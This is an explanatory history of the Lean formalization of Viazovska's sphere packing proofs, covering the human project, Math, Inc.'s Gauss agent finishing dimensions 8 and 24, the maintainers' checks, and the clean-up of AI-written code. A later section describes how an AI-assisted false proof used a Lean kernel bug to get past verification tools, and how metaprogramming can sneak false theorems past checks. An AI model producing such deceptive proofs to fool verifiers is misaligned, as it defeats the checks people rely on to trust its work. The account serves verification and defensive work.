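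Viazovska wrote the first blueprint as a more detailed version of her paper. She announced the project at a workshop in Edinburgh on 31 May 2024, and three people soon joined. Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia had already been adding modular forms to mathlib. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had a new proof of the inequalities at the end of Viazovska's argument. Gareth Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, wrote much of the basic code about packings. That autumn Bhavik Mehta began supervising Hariharan's master's thesis on the construction of the magic function.

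The team kept the code private until Hariharan had submitted the thesis. Viazovska made it public on 13 June 2025, during a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. From 20 October, volunteers met weekly in Pittsburgh and online for a "packathon".

### What the project was for

Flyspeck began because referees could not certify the 3-dimensional proof. Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the correctness of Viazovska's 8-dimensional proof "was never in doubt", and that a formal proof on its own is therefore "close to worthless". Avigad, now Hariharan's doctoral adviser, explains that the participants wanted to understand the result better and to build libraries for later work. In his master's thesis, *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8*, Hariharan (2025) adds the aim of testing how much recent mathematics Lean could handle. He also hoped to finish in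 far less time than Flyspeck took.

These aims sometimes slowed the work. The Cohn–Elkies bound depends on the Poisson summation formula in eight dimensions, and mathlib had the formula only for sums over the integers. In October 2025 Moritz Doll, who had formalized some of the analysis the project used, suggested a short proof that relied on a more advanced theory. The team was following a more elementary textbook proof that required several extra results. In the discussion thread *Weekly Packathons @ CMU*, Hariharan (2025) replied that these results would generalize parts of mathlib, which made them "an opportunity for a bit of library building". By contrast, the Flyspeck team had usually proved lemmas only in the form they needed, which Hales later regretted.

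### Definitions

In the Lean code, a `SpherePacking` consists of a set of centres, a number called the separation, a proof that it is positive, and a proof that any two different centres are at least that far apart. Because a `SpherePacking` includes these proofs, nobody can accidentally apply a theorem about packings to overlapping balls.

The other definitions build up to the main theorem, as Hariharan and colleagues show:

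```
def SpherePacking.density (S : SpherePacking d) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  limsup S.finiteDensity atTop

def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density

theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
  SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

Here `finiteDensity` is the share of a large ball that the packing fills, and `limsup` is the limit superior of that share as the ball grows. The symbol `⨆` is the least upper bound over all packings in dimension `d`. The values belong to `ℝ≥0∞`, the nonnegative numbers together with infinity, so a least upper bound always exists and the definition doesn't require a proof that it is finite.

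A separate definition covers periodic packings, which stay the same when shifted by any vector of some lattice. The Cohn–Elkies argument works for these packings, so the team also had to prove that considering only periodic packings does not lower the highest possible density.

### Modular forms without contour integrals

When the project began, mathlib already had many of the definitions and basic properties of Eisenstein series and theta functions, the modular forms from which Viazovska built her function. It did not have the dimension formula, which gives the number of basic modular forms of each weight. The proof needs it for identities such as

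$$\frac{E_4^3-E_6^2}{1728} = \Delta, \qquad \Delta = q\prod_{n\ge1}(1-q^n)^{24}.$$

Textbooks derive the dimension formula by counting the zeros of a modular form, using an integral around the edge of a region whose lower side is an arc of a circle. That argument relies on Cauchy's theorem, which states that the integral of a function around a closed path is zero if the function is complex-differentiable on and inside the path. When the project went public, Tao pointed out that mathlib had the theorem only for rectangles. Loeffler (2026) notes in *Formalizing modular forms* that someone also has to write down the whole path explicitly and prove which points are inside it, and that the argument becomes much messier if the modular form has zeros on the path.

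David Loeffler, who had worked with Birkbeck on modular forms in mathlib, developed a different strategy with him that uses no such integrals:

1. A modular form of negative weight must be zero. Birkbeck and Loeffler formalized this in autumn 2024. Their proof uses the maximum modulus principle, by which the absolute value of a complex-differentiable function cannot have a peak inside a region unless the function is constant.
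2. The product $\Delta$ is a modular form of weight 12, and it is never zero in the upper half-plane. The hard part is to show that it has the right symmetry under $z \mapsto -1/z$, which follows from the behaviour of $E_2$.
3. If the series of a modular form has no constant term, dividing the form by $\Delta$ therefore gives another modular form, with a weight lower by 12.

The identity above can be proved this way. The series for $E_4^3$ begins $1 + 720q$ and the one for $E_6^2$ begins $1 - 1008q$, so their difference begins $1728q$. Dividing by $\Delta$ gives a modular form of weight 0 that begins with 1728. Subtracting 1728 removes the constant term, so we can divide by $\Delta$ again. The result has weight $-12$, so it must be zero. Therefore $E_4^3 - E_6^2 = 1728\,\Delta$, and the proof uses only the first two coefficients of each series.

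The team also used the dimension formula to prove Ramanujan's identities, which express the derivatives of $E_2$, $E_4$ and $E_6$ as polynomials in the same three series. Lee's proof of the inequalities depends on these identities.

### Lee's proof of the inequalities

Viazovska had checked her two final inequalities with interval arithmetic. By 2024, Dan Romik and Lee had each given another proof of them. Romik's proof needs no interval arithmetic, but it treats $t<1$ and $t\ge1$ separately and uses the exact values of modular forms at $z=i$. The team chose Lee's proof because it is more algebraic and looked easier to formalize.

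The harder inequality, $B(t)>0$, is equivalent to

$$\frac{\phi_0(it)}{-\psi_S(it)} < \frac{36}{\pi^2} \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

The inequality looks odd because it compares functions of different weights, and because $\pi^2$ appears although both functions have series with rational coefficients. *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* (Lee, 2024) explains the constant $36/\pi^2$ as the limit of the functions' ratio as $t$ shrinks to 0. The ratio falls as $t$ grows, and proving this is enough to prove the inequality.

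Multiplying the top and bottom by $\Delta$, and the bottom by another factor of 2, turns the ratio into $F/G$ with $F = \Delta\phi_0$ and $G = -2\Delta\psi_S$. Let a prime stand for the derivative $\frac{1}{2\pi i}\frac{d}{dz}$, which multiplies the coefficient of $q^n$ by $n$. The ratio falls if

$$H = F'G - FG'$$

is positive at every point $it$. Both terms of $H$ have the same weight, and the constant $36/\pi^2$ has disappeared.

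To prove that $H$ is positive, Lee uses the Serre derivative, $\partial_k H = H' - \frac{k}{12}E_2H$. Since $\Delta' = E_2\Delta$, a short calculation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{H(it)}{\Delta(it)^{k/12}} = -2\pi\,\frac{(\partial_kH)(it)}{\Delta(it)^{k/12}}.$$

If $\partial_kH$ is positive, the quotient on the left decreases as $t$ grows. If $H$ is also positive for large $t$, which one can check from the start of its series, then the quotient is positive there and even larger for smaller $t$, so $H$ is positive everywhere. With a suitable $k$, the Serre derivative is much simpler than $H$.

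This leaves a set of identities between polynomials in known modular forms, which Lee checked with algebra software and also proved by hand. The same approach works for all three inequalities in dimension 24, although the third takes more preparation.

### Rectangular paths

Viazovska's paper defines each of the eigenfunctions $a$ and $b$ using four integrals but gives only the endpoints of the integration paths, so the team had to choose the paths. The choice mattered because the proof later applies Cauchy's theorem to integrals along these paths.

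Cauchy's theorem is hard even to state for arbitrary closed paths, because one must first define the inside of a path. That normally requires the Jordan curve theorem, which Hales had formalized in HOL Light but nobody had formalized in Lean. When Hariharan met Hales in Pittsburgh in March 2025, Hales's first question was how the team planned to manage without it. The team did not need the theorem because the proof uses only a few specific paths, and they could describe the region inside each one directly.

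Hariharan made every path out of horizontal and vertical segments, to suit the version of Cauchy's theorem in mathlib. The path from $-1$ to $i$ goes up to $-1+i$ and then across, and the path from $1$ to $i$ goes through $1+i$. This gives six integrals in place of four. He then extended the theorem to infinitely tall rectangles. If $f(z)$ tends to 0 as the imaginary part of $z$ grows, and the integrals along both vertical lines exist, then

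$$\int_{x_1+iy}^{x_1+i\infty} f(z)\,dz = \int_{x_1+iy}^{x_2+iy} f(z)\,dz + \int_{x_2+iy}^{x_2+i\infty} f(z)\,dz.$$

One proves this by applying the ordinary theorem to a rectangle of height $m$ and letting $m$ grow, so that the integral along the top side tends to 0. One can then use the formula to move the six integrals onto vertical lines and combine them into the expression with the squared sine, which gives $a$ and $b$ their roots.

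Tito Sacchi, a student in Pavia, led the work on this expression from December 2025. He described one step as "quite painful" in *Projects*, a thread that Monticone (2025) started. Hariharan had defined the integrals by following a moving point along each path, but the formal Cauchy theorem used plain integrals over intervals, so Sacchi needed extra lemmas to convert one into the other.

### The missing eigenfunction proof

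The choice of rectangles made another step harder. To show that $a$ and $b$ are eigenfunctions, Viazovska substituted $-1/z$ for $z$, which generally turns straight lines into circles. The segment from $-1$ to $-1+i$ becomes a quarter circle from $1$ to $\frac{1+i}{2}$, and the segment from $-1+i$ to $i$ becomes a quarter circle from $\frac{1+i}{2}$ to $i$. One then has to show that the integral along these two arcs equals the integral along the straight segments from $1$ to $1+i$ and then to $i$.

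On paper this is another use of Cauchy's theorem, but the Lean proof needed a new version of the theorem for a region with both straight and curved edges. The region also touches the real line at $1$, where the modular forms are not defined. The proof must also show that the integrands tend to 0 there, which they do because both paths approach the real line vertically.

Hariharan considered replacing each arc with finer and finer staircases, so that the theorem for rectangles would apply at every stage. But it is awkward to define such a sequence of paths in Lean and to prove that the integrals converge. By January 2026 the project still had no formal proof that $a$ and $b$ are eigenfunctions.

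### Steps that are easy to miss on paper

The Cohn–Elkies theorem, as the team used it, applies to functions on eight-dimensional space that decay quickly along with all their derivatives. Viazovska proved this for $a$ and $b$ as functions of the distance $r$ alone, and the paper leaves out the argument that extends it to derivatives in eight dimensions. A theorem in mathlib almost provides that argument. It turns a suitable function $f(s)$ on the whole real line into the function $f(|x|^2)$ in any dimension. But Hariharan's bounds look like $e^{-s}$, which becomes huge when $s$ is negative. This should not matter, since $|x|^2$ is never negative, but he needed a new version of the theorem that uses only $s \ge 0$.

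Integrals also caused trouble, because mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function to be 0. So even if $0\le f\le g$, one has to prove that $g$ is integrable before concluding that the integral of $f$ is at most that of $g$. People rarely spell out this step on paper.

Simple arithmetic with complex numbers was also slow. Lean's standard tool for numerical calculations could not prove that $(1+i)(1+i\cdot i\cdot i)=2$. Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie worked with Heather Macbeth, an expert on automating Lean proofs, to write a tool that splits such an expression into real and imaginary parts and simplifies each separately.

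### Help from AI in late 2025

Several AI companies took an interest once the project was public. In late October 2025, Harmonic offered the team its AI system Aristotle, which writes Lean proofs. Contributors submitted several of its proofs as pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before adding them to the shared code. Pietro Monticone, who had helped set up the project's website, submitted most of them.

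Math, Inc. contacted the team soon afterwards. An earlier version of Gauss had filled 30 `sorry`s, including, according to the Lean community's post, a version of a contour integral that the team had been stuck on for months. Some of these proofs arrived as pull requests, but others never did, and then the company stopped writing to the team. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss.

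The help also gave the maintainers extra work. On 5 December, in the thread *PRs*, Hariharan (2025) asked people to check the list of open pull requests before running an AI system on a file, because two contributions had already duplicated other work.

The team had meanwhile planned a public test of AI systems for ItaLean, a meeting in Bologna that December. The systems would get the project's code, mathlib, a time limit and written proofs for three of the project's tasks, which concerned modular forms, the magic function and the inequalities. To keep the test fair, the organizers wanted to run the systems themselves. Only one company was willing and able to give them access, so they postponed the test.

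Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, joined the project after ItaLean. He had written instructions and tools that help Claude, Anthropic's AI model, work in Lean. Within a few weeks he made 36 pull requests, 16 of which the maintainers had accepted by the time they wrote their history. In January 2026 Birkbeck used Freer's tools to prove a version of the residue theorem, a standard result for calculating integrals along closed paths. Hariharan used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to prove that periodic packings can come as close as one likes to the highest density.

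### The state of the project in January 2026

On 21 January three of the maintainers gave a talk, *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project* (Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck, 2026), in which they described the formalization as ongoing. The main parts stood roughly as follows:

| Part of the proof | In place | Still missing or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Packings and the Cohn–Elkies bound | definitions, the statement of the main theorem, a framework for the bound | Poisson summation in several dimensions |
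| Magic function | definitions of $a$ and $b$, Cauchy's theorem for infinitely tall rectangles | the eigenfunction proof, rapid decay in eight dimensions, some proofs of integrability, the formula with the squared sine |
| Modular forms and inequalities | $E_2$, $\Delta$, the dimension formula, Ramanujan's identities, tools for Lee's proof | the final proofs of the inequalities |

Some of the unfinished parts were well advanced. For example, Freer had proved several of the results that Sacchi needed for the formula with the squared sine.

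According to Hariharan and colleagues, the code was about 20,000 lines long at this point. It included some proofs from AI systems, which the maintainers had already accepted. Birkbeck, who went through the later Gauss code in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan (2026) opened, says that people wrote the key definitions. He had taken a quick look at a list that an AI system other than Gauss compiled for him.

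The only available estimate of the remaining work comes from Math, Inc., which wrote in its announcement that the sphere packing team expected dimension 8 to take six more months "with existing tools". The team does not repeat the figure in its own blog post or paper, and Math, Inc. does not explain how the team arrived at it. The company also had an interest in a high number, because the figure appears in the announcement right next to the five days that Gauss took. Still, six months is plausible. The team had planned to give part of the remaining work to a student as an undergraduate thesis, which suggests it did not expect to finish within weeks.

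If the estimate is right, the whole formalization would have taken about two and a half years from March 2024. That pace would have depended partly on AI, because the existing tools presumably included the AI systems the team was already using. The work would not all have been full-time, since many contributors were students or volunteers.

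## Early 2026: Gauss completes the proofs in dimensions 8 and 24

By 30 January 2026 Gauss had finished the 8-dimensional formalization that Hariharan and Viazovska had begun in March 2024. It completed the 24-dimensional proof within the next few weeks. The project's maintainers learned of the 8-dimensional result only when Math, Inc. told them, and they checked the code before anyone announced it.

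### What Gauss is and how it works

Gauss is an agent, a system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, using other software and reacting to the results. It reads a mathematical text, writes statements and proofs in Lean, and has Lean check them. According to Math, Inc., it also searched the literature as needed during the 24-dimensional run.

The most specific description, in Poiroux (2025), *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, is of an earlier version of Gauss. Poiroux explained that it worked mainly from the lemmas that depend on no others towards the main theorem. When it failed to prove a statement, it analyzed why. The formal statement might be wrong, the step might be too big, or the written text might contain a mistake.

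Math, Inc. has disclosed little else about the system. Jason Rute, who had worked on Flyspeck, thought in the same discussion that it might simply combine existing language models. Someone who attended one of the company's talks that month found the talk "very light on technical details".

The company does not appear to have published how much computing power any of its runs used either. In February 2026 a reader asked how long the 8-dimensional run had taken and how far Gauss had split the work into parallel tasks. Poiroux answered only the first question, in the discussion that Hariharan had opened. Someone asking a question in the September discussion mentioned terabytes of memory, which suggests that many copies of Lean were running at once. Avigad also had the impression that the company had used a lot of computing power, but gave no figure.

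### The prime number theorem in September 2025

The first large proof from Gauss was of the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary prime number theorem states that there are about $x/\ln x$ primes up to $x$. The strong version also limits the error. Let $\psi(x)$ be the sum of $\ln p$ over all powers of primes $p$ up to $x$. Then there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$|\psi(x) - x| \le C\,x\,e^{-c\sqrt{\ln x}} \quad\text{for all } x \ge 2.$$

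Math, Inc. announced the formalization on 11 September 2025. It had taken about three weeks. The company's project page lists about 25,000 lines, with 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote four of the files, on complex analysis and the Riemann zeta function. The company adapted three others from a project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao, changing a few statements and using Gauss to repair the proofs.

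People guided this run closely. They wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of its informal proofs, and rewrote parts of it whenever Gauss got stuck. One lemma, that a certain integral is an antiderivative, was too big a step for Gauss, so they broke it into a network of smaller ones. Many lemmas in the blueprint were so basic that a mathematician would normally leave them unstated. For this reason, Hales calls the result only a "quasi-autoformalization".

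People also checked the most important formal statements, because Gauss sometimes got them wrong. Rute showed how a statement can go wrong with the line `1/2 < 1`. It looks like a fact about fractions, but Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers unless told otherwise. Division then rounds down, so the line states that 0 is less than 1. Lean accepts a proof of this, but the proof doesn't establish the fact about fractions. According to Poiroux, Gauss sometimes used such faulty lemmas in later steps and sometimes skipped them.

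Rute counted about 30 definitions in the code, all very simple. The theorem used concepts that Lean's libraries already contained, and he expected a project that needed many new definitions to be much harder. Sphere packing needed many new definitions, but by January 2026 people had already written the important ones for dimension 8.

### Dimension 8: five days

Math, Inc. used the 8-dimensional proof to test a new and much stronger version of Gauss. Gauss started from the blueprint and the roughly 20,000 lines of Lean in the project's public code. Poiroux identified the exact starting version. In five days Gauss produced a sorry-free proof of the main theorem, and the code grew to 80,000 lines. Hariharan and colleagues report that a clean-up after those five days reduced the code to 60,000 lines and was harder than generating the proof.

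According to Poiroux, unlike in September, the company did not change the blueprint or give Gauss mathematical hints. People did ask Gauss to do three technical jobs: move the code to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files into modules, and correct the project's tool for arithmetic with complex numbers. Poiroux himself merged the result with changes others made to the project in the meantime, and apologized for doing it badly.

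These statements come from the company, and outsiders cannot check all of them. Poiroux declined to share the history of changes between the starting version and the finished code. That history would have shown the order in which Gauss worked and where people stepped in. The company does not say whether it made unsuccessful attempts before the five-day run. But anyone can compare the starting version with the finished code, and the amount of new code is not in dispute.

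Gauss also formalized a result that the theorem didn't need, which was that certain general families of modular forms have only finitely many basic members. The blueprint had mentioned this as a natural corollary. The proof was deleted as unnecessary during the clean-up, but Poiroux restored it within an hour when Birkbeck asked for it.

### How Gauss deformed the contour

The most awkward gap in the human work was the proof that $a$ and $b$, the two parts of the magic function, are eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform. It comes down to showing that certain integrals do not change when straight paths replace arcs of circles. For $a$, the integrand is

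$$F(z) = (z-1)^2\,e^{\pi i r^2 z}\,\phi_0\bigl(-1/(z-1)\bigr),$$

and the two paths from $1$ to $i$ are the pair of quarter circles through $\frac{1+i}{2}$ and the pair of straight segments through $1+i$.

Gauss closed the gap with the Poincaré lemma. In this setting, the lemma implies that any function complex-differentiable throughout a region without holes has an antiderivative $G$ there. The integral along any path from $p$ to $q$ in the region is then $G(q)-G(p)$, so it depends only on the endpoints.

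The Gauss proof uses a wedge-shaped region. The wedge above the point $1$ consists of all $z = x+iy$ with $|x-1| \le y$. It contains both paths and has no holes, but its tip, where both paths start, is on the real line, where $F$ is not defined.

One can get around this by starting both paths slightly above the tip and joining their starting points with a short segment. The integral along the segment has to shrink to 0 as it moves down towards the tip. Within the wedge,

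$$\operatorname{Im}\!\left(\frac{-1}{z-1}\right) = \frac{y}{(x-1)^2+y^2} \ge \frac{1}{2y}.$$

As $y$ tends to 0, the right-hand side tends to infinity, and $\phi_0$ shrinks exponentially as the imaginary part of its argument grows. So $F$ tends to 0 at the tip, and the short segment contributes nothing in the limit. This reasoning would fail for a path that approached the real line almost horizontally, because the imaginary part of $-1/(z-1)$ might stay small.

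The argument for $b$ is the same, with a different modular form in place of $\phi_0$. Gauss proved the result only for paths of these shapes, and the maintainers want to generalize it. Still, Gauss found this proof without human help, whereas in September people had to break down the antiderivative lemma for it.

### Dimension 24: two weeks

Nobody had written a blueprint for the 24-dimensional proof. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss "the paper, nothing else". Gauss completed the proof two weeks later.

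"Nothing else" probably means no other mathematical text, because Gauss also had its own 8-dimensional code. Avigad writes that the 24-dimensional result "builds on the 8-dimensional result", and the two proofs share enough mathematics to make this very likely. The definitions of a packing and of the highest density, as well as the Cohn–Elkies bound, work in any dimension. Both proofs use the same series $E_2$, $E_4$, $E_6$ and $\Delta$, and the new eigenfunctions use the same integration paths. If Gauss reused all this, it started with much of the groundwork done, including the parts that people had spent almost two years on.

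Gauss still had to formalize the Leech lattice, the new and much messier functions, and the three inequalities. The 2016 paper proves these inequalities with a computer calculation whose result Lean cannot simply assume, so Gauss had to find a proof that Lean's kernel would accept. Math, Inc. does not say whether Gauss followed the paper's calculation or Lee's algebraic proof. No one has published a count of how much of the 8-dimensional code the 24-dimensional proof uses.

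So the two weeks don't show how long a formalization from scratch would take. But they are better evidence than the five days of what Gauss could do alone, because no person had divided this proof into small steps in advance.

### Why the line counts and dates differ

Published figures for the size of the code seem to contradict one another. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), for example, gives over 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, while Poiroux gives about 120,000. Most of the figures fit together once it is clear what each one counts:

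| Source | Lines | What the figure probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | 20,000, then 80,000, then 60,000 | dimension 8 before Gauss, after the five days, and after the clean-up |
| Birkbeck, in the discussion opened by Hariharan | about 50,000 | code that Gauss proposed to add for dimension 8 |
| Math, Inc. | from 70,000 to about 200,000 | both dimensions together, before and after dimension 24 |
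| Scientific American | about 120,000 | dimension 24 alone |
| EPFL | over 200,000 | both dimensions, although the text attributes it to dimension 24 |

The 70,000 lines from which Math, Inc. starts are probably the 8-dimensional code partway through its clean-up. The figure matches the original 20,000 lines plus Birkbeck's 50,000, and falls between the 80,000 and 60,000 in the other account. It is therefore not a count of what people had written. Adding 120,000 gives 190,000, close to the announced total.

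At its peak the code had 500,000 lines. The 8-dimensional part never had more than about 80,000, so the 24-dimensional part must have had some 420,000. Gauss also did the clean-up, which cut the 24-dimensional part to less than a third of that size.

In *Scaling up autoformalization* (2026), Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. describes a thousandfold increase in the company's code generation within a year. The company's own list of projects shows a much smaller increase, from 3,500 lines in June 2025 to 200,000 in February 2026, or 57-fold. Even the peak of 500,000 lines is only 143 times the June 2025 figure.

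Gauss had finished the proof in dimension 8 by 30 January, and the joint announcement followed on 23 February. Gauss finished dimension 24 while the maintainers were still checking the 8-dimensional code. The announcement of that result was circulating online by 2 March, which agrees with Hales's recollection that it came about a week after the first. Lichtman writes that Gauss formalized dimension 24 "in the subsequent week", but that is probably the gap between the announcements. The company's page and EPFL both give two weeks for the work itself, and the page describes the two runs together as a three-week effort.

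### The meeting of 30 January and the checks

On the evening of 29 January, Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee in Pittsburgh the next day. Hariharan invited Avigad to join them. According to the maintainers' post on the Lean community blog, Han began by asking for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested focusing on dimension 8 first. Han replied, "Here's the thing about dimension 8: Gauss... finished it."

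The maintainers had assumed the company had lost interest in their project. Hariharan told Scientific American that they had put two years of work into it. Poiroux admitted that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences, and said he understood why its silence might have looked deliberate.

The maintainers then reviewed the 8-dimensional code in private. They made four kinds of checks:

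- They confirmed that Gauss had not changed any of the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning.
- They confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry`.
- They looked briefly for tricks with metaprogramming. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and such a program can try to slip a false theorem past the normal checks.
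- David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, inspected parts of the code by hand and ran lean4checker. This tool takes the compiled theorems and passes them through Lean's kernel again, without running the programs in the original files.

The first check works only if people wrote the definitions. In dimension 24, Gauss presumably wrote the definition of the Leech lattice, so someone has to read that definition and compare it with the usual mathematical one. The maintainers' account does not mention such a comparison. Scientific American reports only that the 24-dimensional code "has since been verified".

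None of these checks shows that the formal proof follows the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that the two can differ. An AI system that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can depart from the text, so its success does not show that the text was correct. In dimension 8, the blueprint differed from Viazovska's paper by using Lee's proof of the inequalities, and the maintainers were still investigating how closely Gauss had followed the blueprint. The code therefore establishes the theorem but does not certify every line of the 2016 paper, just as Flyspeck established the Kepler conjecture without certifying every line of the 1998 proof.

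### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

All four checks depend on the kernel working correctly. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with a number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

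De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to the way Lean's kernel translated some definitions of data types. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their data. For example, a tree can be a point with a list of smaller trees attached. Because this definition puts trees inside another type, lists, the kernel first translates it into a simpler form. If the other type had a parameter that its data never used, the translation dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A user could supply a suitable nonsensical expression to prove a contradiction, and from that prove any statement.

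Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the bug could get a false proof past even comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The false proof also got past nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and the proof's nonsense was hidden in a form that nanoda failed to reject. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but Kumar's test used the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

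Specialists disagree about what this means for independent checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, and that breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case of such a checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs at once, and that up-to-date versions of both kernels reject it. He also reports that a search with a specialized AI system soon found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for using a second checker, though it became public only after Paulson wrote his criticism.

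The Gauss code predates the fix. Lean4checker would not have detected this bug, because it reruns the same kernel, and the list of axioms would have looked normal. Of the maintainers' checks, only the search for metaprogramming tricks could have caught it, because triggering the bug requires sending a definition directly to the kernel. The maintainers could not ban metaprogramming outright, because the project's own tool for complex arithmetic depends on it.

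There is still little reason to doubt the result. An ordinary proof would not trigger the bug by accident, nobody has reported code in the Gauss proofs that exploits it, and mathematicians had accepted both theorems long before. But the checks of early 2026 gave less protection against a deliberately deceptive proof than they seemed to at the time. De Moura now recommends that people recheck their projects with all of Lean's additional kernels. One of these, lean4lean, had the same bug because the faulty part was copied from the official kernel, so the number of kernels matters less than how independently they were written.

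## From March 2026: turning the Gauss code into a usable library

On 26 February 2026, three days after the joint announcement, Martin Dvořák found that the proof of the 8-dimensional theorem in the project's official code was still `sorry`. He asked about this in the discussion Hariharan had opened, and Birkbeck directed him to pull request 341, which contains the Gauss proof. The maintainers had checked that proof but did not intend to add it to the project as it stood.

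Their paper on the result first came out in April 2026 as *A Milestone in Formalization* and was later retitled *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The abstract still describes the February result as a significant milestone, but the new title makes it clearer that the project is not over. Hariharan and colleagues write that the aim was a proof people could read, maintain and reuse, and that the Gauss code did not yet meet that aim.

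### Faults in the Gauss code

The maintainers first commented publicly on the code on the Lean community blog, where they called it extremely impressive, including for its quality, but "still not quite where we'd like it to be". The paper's assessment is more specific.

Some of the proofs run to hundreds of lines. Matthew Ballard had already remarked on "monster proof bodies" in September 2025, in the discussion Poiroux opened about the prime number theorem. Lean accepts long proofs, but they take longer to compile and are harder to repair when a new version of Lean or mathlib breaks a step.

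At the other extreme, Gauss wrote separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. It also proved special cases of theorems already in mathlib. For example, it proved the formula for the Fourier transform of a Gaussian for particular widths, although mathlib has the general formula. Each duplicate must be maintained and can mislead someone searching the code for the general theorem.

Gauss also tended to repeat the same piece of an argument in several places, where a person would usually prove it once as a lemma and then cite it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found the same fault in OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs when he compared 96 of its projects with mathlib. He calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved only once. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible saving, and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Intermediate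 claims also make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer than they would be without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Mathlib's maintainers review everything they accept, so some of the gap probably reflects editing rather than how people write a first draft.

### Definitions without supporting lemmas

The fault hardest to see from outside concerns definitions. When formalizers define a concept, they normally prove a set of basic lemmas about it, which programmers call its API. Others can then use the concept through these lemmas without knowing how the definition works.

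The AI-compiled list that Birkbeck looked through has 161 new definitions. Most are names for simple expressions. For instance, `rightHalfPlane` is the set of complex numbers with a positive real part, and `bContourWeight` is the function $e^{\pi i u z}$. Few have supporting lemmas. Buzzard pointed out that without them, the only way to prove anything about a definition is to unfold it, which means replacing the name with the expression it stands for, so the name mostly adds a step. Birkbeck jokingly suggested that constant unfolding may not be a problem for an AI system.

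Birkbeck did find one new definition, `cuspWidth`, with a few supporting lemmas. It measures how far one has to shift $z$ before a modular form's symmetries make its values repeat. Gauss defined it only for groups of $2\times2$ matrices with whole-number entries and determinant 1. Mathlib already had a version for groups of invertible matrices with real entries, so anyone who needs the wider setting has no use for the new one. Birkbeck thought AI systems still struggled to prove results in more generality than their immediate goal required. The Flyspeck team had also often settled for narrower versions to save labour.

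### Why shortening the code was not enough

Hariharan and colleagues found it harder to cut the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 than to generate the proof, though they do not say how they measured the difficulty. They conclude that the next challenge for autoformalization is to write good, reusable code.

One likely reason is that Lean can check every proof an AI system tries, but no comparable tool can check whether a lemma is general enough or a definition is right for later work. That depends on what other people will want to prove.

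Shortening code can make it less useful. The clean-up deleted the general result on modular forms that Birkbeck wanted for mathlib. Cutting a quarter of the lines also did not fix the faults described above, which remain in the 60,000-line version.

### Verifying a theorem and building a library

These faults matter because the team's aims, as Avigad stresses, were understanding and libraries. A long, repetitive proof is good enough to make sure that a theorem is true, but nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem.

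Avigad also describes the team's fears when it learned of the Gauss proof, an episode Ballard called a "drive-by proving". The team worried that the company would present the result purely as a success for AI, although it depended on almost two years of work, mostly by early-career researchers. It worried more that the company would declare the project "done". Nobody would then have much incentive to revise the code, since the credit for formalizing the theorem would already have gone to someone else.

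Math, Inc. agreed to credit the team properly in the announcements and promised to help revise the code in the open, so the outcome was not the one the team had feared. In March, Avigad described the Lean community as cautiously optimistic about the arrangement.

The problem of incentives goes beyond this project. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) argues that AI's successes at proving theorems are crowding out other work, including carefully curated libraries. Companies have spent billions on proving theorems, he writes, orders of magnitude more than anyone has spent on more creative uses of AI in mathematics. Young mathematicians who work on formal methods often have to publish in computer science, and mathematics departments give them no credit for that when hiring. Many have left for technology companies. The sphere packing project depends on people at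 this stage of their careers.

In his August talk *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, Hariharan (2026) distinguished between goals that people tend to conflate under the word "formalization". A theorem is verified once a proof assistant has accepted a proof of it. Canonising it means adding it to a shared library in a form that other people can build on. He discussed his own project under the heading "Canonising a Verification", so the proof had already been verified but still had to be made into a library.

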